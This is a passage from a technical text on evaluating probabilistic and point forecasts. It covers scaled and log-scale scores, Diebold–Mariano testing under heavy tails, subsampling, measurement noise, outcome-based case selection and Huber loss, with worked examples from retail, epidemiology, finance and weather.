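*The M5 uncertainty competition* used this approach for nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, of each Walmart series. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) explains that the organisers then weighted each series' scaled loss by its dollar sales in the last 28 days of the training data. The competition's 12 levels of aggregation, from single products in single stores up to total sales, each had the same total weight.

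The choice of weights affected which entries did well. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an entry that came sixth of 909, with a score of 0.162 against the winner's 0.154. That entry had the best result for single products in single stores, the level that matters most for restocking shelves.

Scaling can also create new outliers. If a series has hardly changed in the past, its divisor is tiny and its scaled loss can be very large. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) notes that the divisor is zero for a product that has just started selling and has sold the same number every day since. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) calculates the divisor only from periods with demand, so that long runs of zeros do not shrink it.

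A past outlier has the opposite effect. Suppose a product's sales alternate between 10 and 11 for 101 days, so the average change is 1. If sales jump to 1,000 on one day in the middle, which may be a recording error, two of the 100 changes become about 990 and the average rises to about 21. The product then counts for about one twentieth of what it should. Dividing by the root mean squared change instead would be worse, since that rises to about 140.

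Scaling does not reduce the loss from an extreme outcome in the test period relative to its series' other losses, because it divides every loss in the series by the same number.

### Scoring the logarithm of counts

In an epidemic, counts vary in size over time as well as between places. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends also taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the observed counts before calculating the weighted interval score. This is safe for quantiles because the logarithm preserves order, so the 0.9-quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 0.9-quantile. Means do not have this property, which is why the insurance model fitted to logarithms produced forecasts that were far too low.

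On the log scale, errors are relative. Suppose cases rise from 100 to 200 while one model forecasts 100 and another forecasts 400. Their absolute errors are 100 and 200, so the model that missed the growth scores better on the natural scale. On the log scale both errors are 0.69, because one forecast is half the true number and the other is double it. Bosse and colleagues show that the absolute error on the log scale equals the absolute difference between the forecast and actual growth rates, multiplied by the length of the forecast period.

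Seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022 ranked differently on the natural and log scales. The natural scale gave the largest penalties to forecasts that kept rising after a wave had peaked, while the log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave.

Which emphasis is better depends on the user. Bracher and colleagues have argued that large outbreaks should get more weight because they matter most for public health. A health ministry that wants early warning would care more about the start of a wave.

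Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every number before taking logs. A forecast of 0 cases when 20 occur then receives the same penalty as a forecast of 1,000 when 21,020 occur. If they added 10 instead, the forecast of 0 would be penalized only as much as a forecast of 1,000 when 3,020 occur. When they tried adding 0.001, the smallest locations received the largest weight.

The logarithm has to be applied to the forecasts and observations before they are scored. Taking the logarithm of the score instead also shrinks large values, but the result is no longer proper, and in their simulation it gave better scores to overconfident forecasts.

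Bosse and colleagues used an interval score but still removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts, which were erroneous and had an excessive influence on the averages. They did so to illustrate the effect of the logarithm, and they advise against removing forecasts in a regular evaluation.

### Dividing by the forecast's own spread

The scaled CRPS of Bolin and Wallin takes the scale from the forecast itself. If D is the average distance between two random draws from the forecast distribution, then

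scaled CRPS = average distance from y to a random draw / D + ½ log D

Dividing by D alone would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. The ½ log D term offsets this reward just enough to keep the score proper.

Bolin and Wallin call the resulting property local scale invariance. Suppose a forecaster misjudges the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is ten times as large, this mistake adds ten times as much to the expected CRPS and a hundred times as much to the expected squared loss, but the same amount to the expected scaled CRPS. In their two-model example, the narrow model has the better average scaled CRPS, 1.70 against 2.09.

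In a model of the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, while the scaled CRPS changed much less. In a simulation of a series with changing volatility, the scaled CRPS picked the correct model more often than the CRPS and about as often as the logarithmic score.

But the scaled CRPS lacks the stable rankings that pinball loss provides. As an outcome becomes more extreme, the scaled CRPS grows at a rate of 1/D, so it grows faster for the narrower of two forecasts, and the difference between their scores has no limit. In the two-model example, the narrow model scores better when Y₂ is 0.5, but the wide model scores better once Y₂ falls below about −11.5, and its advantage grows as Y₂ falls further. Combining the scaled CRPS with the bounded distance fixes this but loses exact scale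 invariance. In the spatial simulation, this combination did well both with and without an outlier, and Bolin and Wallin recommend it for data of that kind.

The scaled CRPS also cannot score a single-number forecast, because D would be zero. And users do not always want large and small quantities treated equally. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where removing the effect of scale would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one.

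## Testing whether a difference in average score is due to chance

Two equally good forecasts almost never get the same average score, because the outcomes used to score them are only a sample. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test that is usually used to check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. It uses only the score differences, so the cap on pinball differences helps here too. But the standard version assumes that the differences have a finite variance, which can be false under either loss.

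### The Diebold–Mariano test

Write d for A's loss minus B's loss on one outcome. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of d is zero. To test it, the forecaster averages the n observed differences and estimates the standard error, which is how much such an average typically varies from one sample to the next. If the differences are independent, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The test statistic is

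average of d / standard error

In a large sample with finite variance, this statistic is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects it when the statistic is below −1.96 or above 1.96. If the test rejects, the sign of the statistic shows which forecast to prefer (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015), and here a negative sign favours A.

The table applies the test to the earlier ten-day example, in which A always forecasts 10, B always forecasts 14, and the outcome is 10 on every day but the last.

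| Loss | Last outcome | Average difference | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | 100 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Squared | 100 | 56 | 72 | 0.78 |
| Squared | 1,000 | 776 | 792 | 0.98 |

Ten outcomes are too few for the normal approximation, but the pattern is the same in longer series. Under pinball loss, the outlier's size does not affect the statistic. Under squared loss, a larger outlier raises both the average and the standard error, and the statistic approaches 1, so one enormous outlier cannot produce a significant result by itself. B's large lead on squared loss is not significant, which is correct because it comes from one day and is weak evidence.

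Score differences on nearby days are often correlated, because a forecast that is too low today is often too low tomorrow as well. The standard error then has to be based on the long-run variance:

long-run variance = variance of d + 2 × (covariance of differences one day apart + two days apart + …)

standard error = √(long-run variance / n)

Diebold and Mariano noted that the errors of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead are related only if they are fewer than k steps apart, so the sum can stop there. Real forecasts are not ideal, so the user has to decide how many days to include. According to *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, estimating the long-run variance is the main source of error in short samples. Even without heavy tails, the standard test can reject a true null hypothesis much too often, and a different reasonable choice of days can reverse the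 result. The package offers methods that adjust the critical values for the uncertainty in the estimated variance.

### Extreme values missing from the sample

Suppose the score difference is close to −1 on 999 days in 1,000 and is 999 on the remaining day. The expected difference is zero, so the two forecasts are equally good. A sample of 250 days has a 78% chance of not including the large difference. The daily differences are then all close to −1, and the test gives overwhelming evidence that A is better.

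An outlier in the sample inflates the standard error and makes the test cautious. An outlier that has not appeared yet is more dangerous, because the average and the standard error are then both too small. A longer series solves the problem in this example, since the chance of seeing no large difference in 10,000 days is only 0.005%. But if the differences have infinite variance, even a very long sample probably lacks some larger and rarer values that matter for the average.

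### The tail index of a loss and of a score difference

The tail index κ (kappa) makes this precise. A variable X has tail index κ if, for large x,

probability that |X| exceeds x ≈ constant × x^(−κ)

Doubling x then divides the probability by 2^κ, which is 8 when κ = 3 and about 2.8 when κ = 1.5. The average of |X|^p is finite if p is below κ and infinite if it is above κ. The variance is therefore infinite when κ is below 2, and the mean is infinite or undefined when κ is below 1.

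Squaring the errors halves their tail index κ. A squared error exceeds x when the error exceeds √x in size, which has probability proportional to (√x)^(−κ) = x^(−κ/2). Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, point out that squared errors can therefore have infinite variance even when the errors have finite variance. Pinball loss keeps the index κ because it multiplies the error by a constant on each side of zero.

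The test depends on the differences between the two forecasts' scores, which can have much lighter tails than the losses themselves. If both forecasts are fixed numbers, the difference in squared loss is a linear function of the outcome and has the same tail index as the outcome, while the difference in pinball loss is bounded.

| Quantity, with fixed forecasts | Tail index | Variance is finite if |
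|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | κ/2 | κ is above 4 |
| Pinball loss | κ | κ is above 2 |
| Difference in squared loss | κ | κ is above 2 |
| Difference in pinball loss | none, because it is bounded | always |

With fixed forecasts and pinball loss, the test works even for Cauchy outcomes, which have no mean. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0 and 1, the difference in score has an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Around 76 independent outcomes are enough to give the test an 80% chance of detecting that 0 is the better forecast of the median.

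Squared loss is least reliable for forecasts of financial volatility. Economists often estimate the tail index of stock returns at about 3. Realised variance, which measures volatility by summing squared returns over a day, then has an index of 3/2. Squaring the error of a variance forecast halves the index again, to 3/4. Since this is below 1, the expected squared error can be infinite, in which case the average squared error does not converge to a finite value, however many days it covers. If the forecasts were fixed, the difference between two squared errors would still have an index of 3/2 and a finite mean. But variance forecasts usually depend on past squared returns, so they can be as heavy-tailed as the variance itself and lower the index of the difference to 3/4 as well.

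Real forecast comparisons show evidence of such heavy tails. In *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, Yamashita (2021) presented joint work with Kim and Meddahi on score differences from two published studies of variance forecasts. Most of the estimated tail indices were below 2, and Frederiksen and colleagues report that some estimates in the full paper were below 1. These estimates are imprecise because they rely on the few largest values, but they don't support the assumption of finite variance.

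When the index is below 1, the statistic does not grow with the sample size, so more data do not help the test detect a difference. Frederiksen and colleagues propose multiplying the statistic by the average absolute difference, which does grow. The modified test can detect that the expected difference is either undefined or not zero. It cannot by itself show which forecast is better, because neither is better on average when the expected difference is undefined.

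### False rejections

Frederiksen and colleagues measured how the standard test performs when the tail index is between 1 and 2, where the expected score difference exists but its variance is infinite. They simulated score differences with a true mean of zero, each depending partly on the previous one, and applied the test at the 5% level to 10,000 samples of each kind. When extreme differences were equally likely to favour either forecast, rejection rates for samples of 1,000 differences were between 4.9% and 7.6%, fairly close to the nominal 5%.

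They then made 90% of the extreme differences positive. The table shows the share of samples in which the standard test and the subsampling test described below rejected the true null hypothesis.

| Tail index | Standard, 1,000 observations | Standard, 100,000 | Subsampling, 1,000 | Subsampling, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
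| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

With an index of 1.1, the standard test is wrong in 71% of samples, and a hundred times as much data makes no difference. This happens because, as in the example with a rare difference of 999, most samples contain too few of the large positive values that would balance the many small negative ones. The test uses a normal distribution with an average of 0. According to a formula that Frederiksen and colleagues derive, if successive differences are independent, the average value of the statistic in large samples should be about −4.7 for an index of 1.1, −0.6 for 1.5 and −0.1 for 1.9.

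When the tails are symmetric, the extremes missing from the sample are equally likely to be on either side, and an extreme that does occur pushes the test statistic towards 1 or −1, well inside the critical values. A heavy tail therefore distorts the test most when one forecast is much more prone to very large losses than the other. Yamashita also finds that the distortion is worst when the tails are both heavy and asymmetric.

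### Subsampling

Subsampling replaces the normal critical values with values taken from the data. Frederiksen and colleagues first calculate

T = sum of d / √(sum of d²)

for the whole sample. They then calculate the same statistic for every block of b consecutive observations, where b is 1.5 × √n rounded down. A sample of 1,000 gives 954 overlapping blocks of 47 observations. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T for the whole sample is below the 0.025-quantile of the block statistics or above their 0.975-quantile.

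This works because an extreme difference enters both the numerator and the denominator of T. In large samples, T then has nearly the same distribution for a block as for the whole series, even if the variance is infinite. The block statistics also reflect any skewness and correlation between nearby days, so the user does not have to estimate the tail index or the long-run variance.

The table shows that subsampling helps a great deal but does not always work. With an index of 1.1, the subsampling test still rejects a true null hypothesis in 50% of samples of 1,000 and 15% of samples of 100,000. Averages converge very slowly when the index is close to 1. A hundred times as much data makes the typical error of an average ten times smaller if the variance is finite, 4.6 times smaller with an index of 1.5, and only 1.5 times smaller with an index of 1.1. This slow convergence also makes a real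 difference hard to detect.

Subsampling loses little power when the score differences have finite variance. In simulations with Student t distributions, the two tests detected real differences about equally often when the tail index was 3 or more. When the index was closer to 2, the standard test did better with symmetric tails and subsampling did better with lopsided ones. The subsampling result can depend on the block length, and no rule for choosing that length is best in all cases. Frederiksen and colleagues use a simple formula, while Yamashita uses the estimated weight and lopsidedness of the tails to set the range of possible lengths.

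### Forecasts for the won–dollar exchange rate

Pinball loss can have infinite variance when the forecasts vary. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten ways of forecasting the 0.05-quantile of the daily return on the South Korean won against the US dollar, a risk measure banks call value-at-risk. They fitted the models to data from the 1990s and scored the forecasts on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Three methods calculate value-at-risk from a rolling window of 125, 250 or 500 days. Four are GARCH models, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return, as in Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset. The other three adjust the forecast each day according to how the last one performed.

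One of the GARCH models is significantly better than all nine rivals on the standard test, but its advantage over the three rolling windows is not significant on the subsampling test. The next table shows these three comparisons. Positive values favour the GARCH model.

| Rival | Standard statistic (limit 1.96) | Subsampling statistic | Limits from subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125-day window | 2.96 | 3.42 | −1.98 to 3.61 |
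| 250-day window | 3.20 | 3.98 | −2.11 to 4.89 |
| 500-day window | 3.76 | 5.23 | −2.09 to 6.29 |

The differences between the 500-day window and the GARCH model have an estimated tail index of about 1.5, so their variance appears to be infinite. The heavy tail comes from volatility. In a GARCH model, the return is σ × Z, where σ is the day's volatility and Z is a random shock, and the forecast is σ × c, where c is the 0.05-quantile of Z. The pinball loss is therefore

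σ × (pinball loss of forecasting c when the outcome is Z)

and σ can have a heavy tail even if Z does not. The gap between the two forecasts, which sets the cap on their score difference, also tends to grow with volatility. If one model forecasts −1.6σ and another −1.8σ, the gap is 0.1 percentage points on a calm day when σ is 0.5%, and 1 percentage point in a crisis when σ is 5%. Each day's difference still has a cap, but no single cap holds for all days.

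Frederiksen and colleagues suggest that the two tests disagree because the differences are lopsided as well as heavy-tailed. About 86% of the largest 1% of differences count against the rolling window. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because rare large positive differences pushed the statistic down in their simulations. Here, that would produce false rejections in favour of the rolling window, but the standard test favoured the GARCH model.

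Long runs of poor forecasts probably matter too. After a jump in volatility, forecasts from a 500-day window can be wrong for months. T is about 1 when a block contains one very large positive difference, but 5 when it contains 25 equally large ones. This would explain why the upper limit rises with the length of the window. The standard test allowed only for correlation between days up to 20 days apart.

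The rolling windows still had higher average losses than the GARCH model, and 26 years of data may not be enough to tell whether the methods differ. The subsampling result therefore does not show that they are equally good.

### Few outcomes beyond an extreme quantile

At extreme quantile levels, rankings are unreliable even when the score differences are bounded. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* simulates independent daily returns from a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and compares two forecasts of the 0.01-quantile. The correct forecast is −2.65 standard deviations, while a model that wrongly assumes a normal distribution forecasts −2.33. For a $1,000,000 portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1%, these forecasts correspond to losses of about $26,100 and $23,000.

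The normal model scores slightly better whenever the return is above both forecasts. When the return is below both, the correct model scores better, and the difference is 99 times as large. About 1.5% of returns are below −2.33, or fewer than four a year. In about 2% of years there are none, and the normal model then scores better every day.

The table shows how often the Diebold–Mariano test, at the 5% level, finds each model significantly better.

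| Quantile level | Days | Correct model better | Normal model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 251 | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 76.8% | 0.0% |

With one year of data at the 0.01 level, a significant result is more likely to favour the wrong model than the correct one. When volatility changes over time, as it does in real markets, the difference is significant in favour of the correct model in 0.5% of one-year samples and in favour of the wrong one in 10.1%. When a sample ranks the models wrongly, the estimated standard error is often too low as well, because the sample lacks the extreme returns that would have corrected both.

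The test misses understated risk more often than overstated risk. When a bank understates its risk by reporting its 0.015-quantile instead of its 0.01-quantile, the test detects the error in 1% of one-year samples and 15% of ten-year samples. It detects the opposite error, reporting the 0.005-quantile, in 14% of one-year samples and 45% of ten-year samples. The paper recommends several years of data for extreme quantile levels, but a longer period is also more likely to include a lasting change in the market.

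*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the number of outcomes beyond the forecasts is the real sample size. The interval score ranks prediction intervals by width alone until an outcome falls outside one of them. In a simulation with 250 normally distributed outcomes and intervals meant to miss 1% of them, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples, although fewer than 0.1% of samples had no misses. The paper also proves that when only a few misses are likely, any test that keeps to its stated error rate has almost no chance of detecting the better forecast.

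In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast electricity demand minus local generation in 14 regions of Great Britain. For the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, their better models had an average pinball loss more than 10% below that of a standard benchmark, a clearly significant improvement under the Diebold–Mariano test. They did not use pinball loss to compare extreme quantiles because they considered the scores too variable. Instead, they checked whether the right share of outcomes fell beyond each quantile, and among the forecasts that passed, they preferred those with the narrowest intervals. This check also needs data in the tails, but at the 0.0005 level, one of several they consider for setting reserve capacity, a year of half-hourly data should contain only about nine outcomes beyond the quantile.

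## Deciding how to treat an extreme observation

A test can show that a ranking is uncertain, but not how to treat the extreme value causing the uncertainty. A typing error, an imprecise measurement and a real flood can all produce the same number, yet a loss that suits one of them can give wrong rankings with another. The forecaster should therefore check whether the value affects the ranking, find out where it came from, and only then choose a treatment.

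### Checking whether one case decides the ranking

The simplest check is to leave out one case at a time and rank the forecasts again. Removing a case subtracts its score difference from the total, so the ranking reverses only if the winner's advantage on that case is larger than its total lead. The table applies this check to the ten-day example, in which A always forecasts 10, B always forecasts 14, and the outcome is 10 on nine days and 100 on the last. Positive numbers mean B scored better.

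| Loss | Average difference, all days | Without the last day | Without one ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 56 | −16 | 64 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | −1.6 | −2 | −1.56 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 |

B's lead depends on the last day under both squared loss and pinball loss with τ = 0.95. A's lead under pinball loss with τ = 0.5 does not depend on any one day.

The most influential case may not have the most extreme outcome. If both forecasters predict 10 on a day when sales are 1,000, the score difference is zero and the day has no effect on the ranking. The day after a spike can matter much more if the models use the previous day's sales as a predictor. Sorting the cases by score difference is therefore better than sorting them by outcome.

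Removing one observation at a time can miss the combined influence of two outliers. If two of the ten outcomes were 100, B would still lead on squared loss if either one were removed, but not if both were. To catch this, the forecaster can keep removing the most influential cases and report how many it takes to reverse the ranking. When extremes come in runs, as in a financial crisis, leaving out whole weeks or months makes more sense.

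A reversal shows that very little evidence supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. If the 100 was a real sale, B is still the better forecast of the mean for those ten days.

### Recording errors

If the original receipt shows 10 and someone typed 100, the remedy is to correct the number and recalculate the scores. The models may also need refitting, since the wrong value could have entered the training data or served as a predictor for later days.

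If the true value is lost, the forecaster can treat the day as missing, provided that independent evidence, such as a maintenance log for a faulty sensor, points to an error. Removing values just because they are far from the forecasts is riskier, because it also removes extreme values that were recorded correctly.

Some data errors will go unnoticed. Pinball loss at a central quantile level limits how much they can distort a ranking of forecasts, but this helps only users who can work with a median or another central quantile. Users who need a mean have to rely on cleaning the data, because under every consistent score for the mean, the difference between two forecasts' scores keeps growing as the outcome becomes more extreme.

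### Noise in every measurement

Many outcomes are measured with a small or moderate error every time rather than a large error now and then, as in early estimates of economic growth. If these errors average zero given everything the forecasters knew, squared loss has an advantage over pinball loss.

Suppose the true outcome is y but the forecaster only sees y + e, where e is the noise. The difference in squared loss between forecasts a and b becomes

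(b − a) × (2(y + e) − a − b)

The noise enters only through the term 2(b − a) × e, which averages to zero, so the expected difference is the same as with perfect measurements.

Pinball loss lacks this property. Suppose the true outcome is standard normal, with a 0.9-quantile of 1.28, and the noise is normal with variance 3. The noisy outcomes then have variance 4 and a 0.9-quantile of 2.56. The table compares the correct forecast of 1.28 with a forecast of 2.3.

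| Forecast | Expected pinball loss (τ = 0.9), true outcomes | Same, noisy outcomes | Expected squared loss, true outcomes | Same, noisy outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.176 | 0.444 | 2.64 | 5.64 |
| 2.3 | 0.234 | 0.354 | 6.29 | 9.29 |

The noise reverses the ranking under pinball loss, and more data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Under squared loss, it adds 3 to both scores, so the difference stays at 3.65.

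*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, Bregman scores are the only strictly consistent losses that keep the expected score difference between two forecasts unchanged under all unbiased noise in the outcomes. These are the consistent scores for the mean. For quantiles, the expected difference stays the same for every pair of forecasts only if the noisy and true outcomes have the same distribution.

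For a particular pair of forecasts, the expected difference in pinball loss depends only on the share of outcomes below each point between them, so errors that leave those shares unchanged don't affect the comparison. If the forecasts are 10 and 14, typing 2,000 instead of 20 changes none of these shares, but noise in every measurement moves many outcomes across the points between 10 and 14. Pinball loss is therefore robust to such typing errors but not to noise. Squared loss is robust to noise because the errors cancel, but not to typing errors that only add zeros, since these don't cancel.

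The distortion can be small. Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated a case that should suit absolute error, with symmetric outcomes and symmetric noise. One forecast was right on average but erratic, and the other was always 0.8 too low. Measured against the true outcomes, both had an expected absolute error of about 1.04. Noise with half the variance of the outcomes created a spurious difference of only 0.005, so they used samples of 5,000 to 20,000 to show its effect on tests. The test rejected the true null hypothesis of equal expected error too often, especially in larger samples. They advise extreme caution in reading earlier studies that used absolute error to compare forecasts of inflation and economic growth. But if the noise in those studies was modest and roughly symmetric, it may have changed few rankings. The danger is greater for high and low quantiles, which noise pushes outwards.

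The noise still affects squared loss by making its score differences more variable. In the normal example, the variance of the outcomes rises from 1 to 4, so comparing two fixed forecasts with the same precision requires about four times as many observations.

Hoga and Dimitriadis illustrate this with forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2019. They compared forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead, expecting the more recent forecasts to be better. The evidence for this was stronger with the latest revised growth figures than with the first published estimates in all 12 comparisons, but none of the results with the revised figures was significant at the 5% level.

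### Forecasts of volatility

Financial volatility is an extreme case of noisy measurement because nobody observes the true variance of a day's return. Researchers use a proxy instead, such as the squared return, which is unbiased if the expected return is zero but is very noisy and often extreme. Many researchers worried that a few large values would determine their forecast rankings, and some replaced squared error with absolute error or other losses less sensitive to those values.

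Patton (2011) showed in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* that such losses can be lower on average for a worse forecast than for the true variance. For normally distributed returns, the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is less than half the true variance, as in Gneiting's simulation. The best forecast is 0.64 times the true variance if the error is squared after taking square roots of the forecast and the proxy, and three times the true variance if the percentage error is squared. Heavier tails make these distortions larger.

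Of the nine losses that Patton examined, only squared error and QLIKE, the ratio-based score for the mean, rank forecasts in the same order with an unbiased proxy as with the true variance. He calls such losses "robust", meaning robust to noise in the proxy, and notes that they are generally not robust to outliers. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense could choose squared error in the mistaken belief that it resists outliers.

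Better measurements reduce the problem for the other losses. Realised variance, which adds up squared returns within the day, is a less noisy proxy. In a simple model of prices, the best forecast under the square-root loss is 0.96 times the true variance with half-hourly returns and 0.99 with five-minute returns. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that such proxies also make the score differences less variable, so tests detect real differences more often.

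The two losses that pass can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share price over 2,500 days: a plain average over the past 60 days and an average that gives more weight to recent days. The weighted average scored better under QLIKE, and the difference was significant at the 5% level with the less noisy proxies. The plain average scored better under squared error, but not significantly.

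Patton's guarantee also applies only to expected scores. Wang, An and Zhu (2021) point out in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* that the ranking in a finite sample can still be wrong, especially when the proxy has heavy tails. They propose capping extreme squared returns before using them as a proxy, which introduces some bias but makes the average score less erratic. The cap rises with the square root of the sample size, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate. When they compared Bitcoin volatility forecasts, the capped and ordinary proxies led to similar conclusions in long samples, and the capped proxy led to more stable conclusions in short samples.

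### Real extreme events

Selecting cases by their outcome changes which forecast is best. This happens when someone deletes a real extreme value as unrepresentative, and also when someone who cares about disasters scores only the extreme cases.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* demonstrates this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts it. The unconditional forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average. The extremist also knows μ but predicts μ + 2.5. The last two columns include only outcomes above 1.64, which are the highest 5%.

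| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when outcomes are above 1.64. Those outcomes average about 2.06, and on average only a third of that was predictable. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. Switching from squared to absolute error does not help, because the problem comes from selecting cases by their outcomes.

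The general argument starts from a proper score for a whole forecast distribution. Suppose an evaluator multiplies this score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If g is the true density of the outcome, the forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to

w(y) × g(y)

instead of g(y), as *Forecaster's Dilemma* explains. Deleting a case has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a weight of zero. The next table shows what each practice does to the best forecasts of the mean and the 0.9-quantile when the outcomes are standard normal.

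| Cases scored | Best forecast under squared loss | Best forecast under pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.28 |
| All except the highest 5% | −0.11 | 1.06 |
| Only the highest 5% | 2.06 | 2.58 |

If you delete the highest 5% of outcomes, the 0.9-quantile of the remaining data is the 0.855-quantile of the original data. A shop that chose its forecaster using the remaining data would run out of stock on 14.5% of days instead of the intended 10%. The bias is larger when the outcomes are skewed. In the ten-day example, deleting the outcome of 100 lowers the mean from 19 to 10.

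Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Forecaster's Dilemma* used the CRPS to compare four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time scored best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, it scored worse than a simpler version with fixed coefficients. All four models also appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible and suggests that selecting cases had distorted the scores.

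An evaluator can safely select cases by something known before the outcome, such as the forecast itself. For example, they can compare two models on days when either predicted a storm, but can't safely limit the comparison to days when a storm came.

Some proper scores for whole forecast distributions also emphasise extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference at each threshold x inside the CRPS integral by a weight w(x), but still scores every case. In the simulation, it again ranked the perfect forecaster first, although with all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the lead over the unconditional forecaster was small (0.018 against 0.019). If no outcome in the sample exceeds the chosen threshold, this score favours whichever forecast gives extremes the lower probability, even if that forecast is wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* found that such weighting did not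 consistently increase the power of tests, and concluded that scoring all available cases is arguably the only remedy.

### Huber loss

A forecaster who keeps every case can still choose a loss that gives large errors less weight, such as Huber loss, which is quadratic only up to a limit. For an error of size e and a limit c that the user chooses,

Huber loss = e²/2 if e is at most c, and c × e − c²/2 if e is larger

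Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the best forecast under this loss the Huber mean. It is the point where the total distance to the outcomes above equals the total distance to those below, with any distance longer than c counted as c. For the outcomes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 114, the Huber mean is 12 (the median) if c is 2 or less, 12.25 if c is 3, 16.5 if c is 20, and 32 (the mean) if c is 82 or more. As c grows, the Huber mean moves from the median to the mean. It usually lies between them, but not for every distribution.

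Huber loss, like pinball loss, limits the score difference between two forecasts, in its case to c times the gap between them. The choice of c can still decide the ranking. In the ten-day example, A has the lower loss if c is below 18, and B does if c is above 18.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses Huber loss to compare its meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. The Bureau had never specified whether a forecast of the daily maximum should be a mean, a median or something else. According to Taggart, a team there started instead from which errors the public seemed to dislike. Anecdotal evidence suggested that people tolerate errors of about 1°C but not of 4 or 5°C, and that an error of 9°C does little more harm to the Bureau's reputation than one of 8°C. The team turned this evidence into two preferences, shown in the table, and looked for a loss that satisfied both.

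| Errors | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean Huber loss, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1°C (preferred) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One of 4°C and four of zero | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One of 9°C and one of zero (preferred) | 40.5 | 4.5 | 11.25 |
| One of 8°C and one of 4°C | 40 | 6 | 13.5 |

Huber loss with c = 3 satisfies both comparisons, whereas absolute error fails the first and squared error fails the second. The Bureau has since used Huber loss for minimum and hourly temperatures, dewpoint and wind speed, with a different limit where appropriate. A fixed limit works well for temperatures in one unit, but it would work poorly for a mix of small and large sales series, as would the bounded CRPS.

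Huber loss and squared error on logarithms also lack squared loss's protection against noise, because for each, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is not the mean.

### The median or trimmed mean of losses

Another common approach is to keep squared or absolute error but take the median or a trimmed mean of the losses instead of their average. The median does not depend on how large the worst half of the losses are. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the largest losses and averages the rest.

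These summaries resist outliers, but they change the target. The next table shows the best constant forecast for outcomes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has many small values and a few large ones.

| Summary of the losses | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean squared loss | 1 |
| Mean Huber loss, c = 1 | 0.84 |
| Mean squared loss without the largest 10% of losses | 0.74 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.69 |
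| Mean absolute error without the largest 10% of losses | 0.60 |
| Median squared or absolute error | 0.35 |

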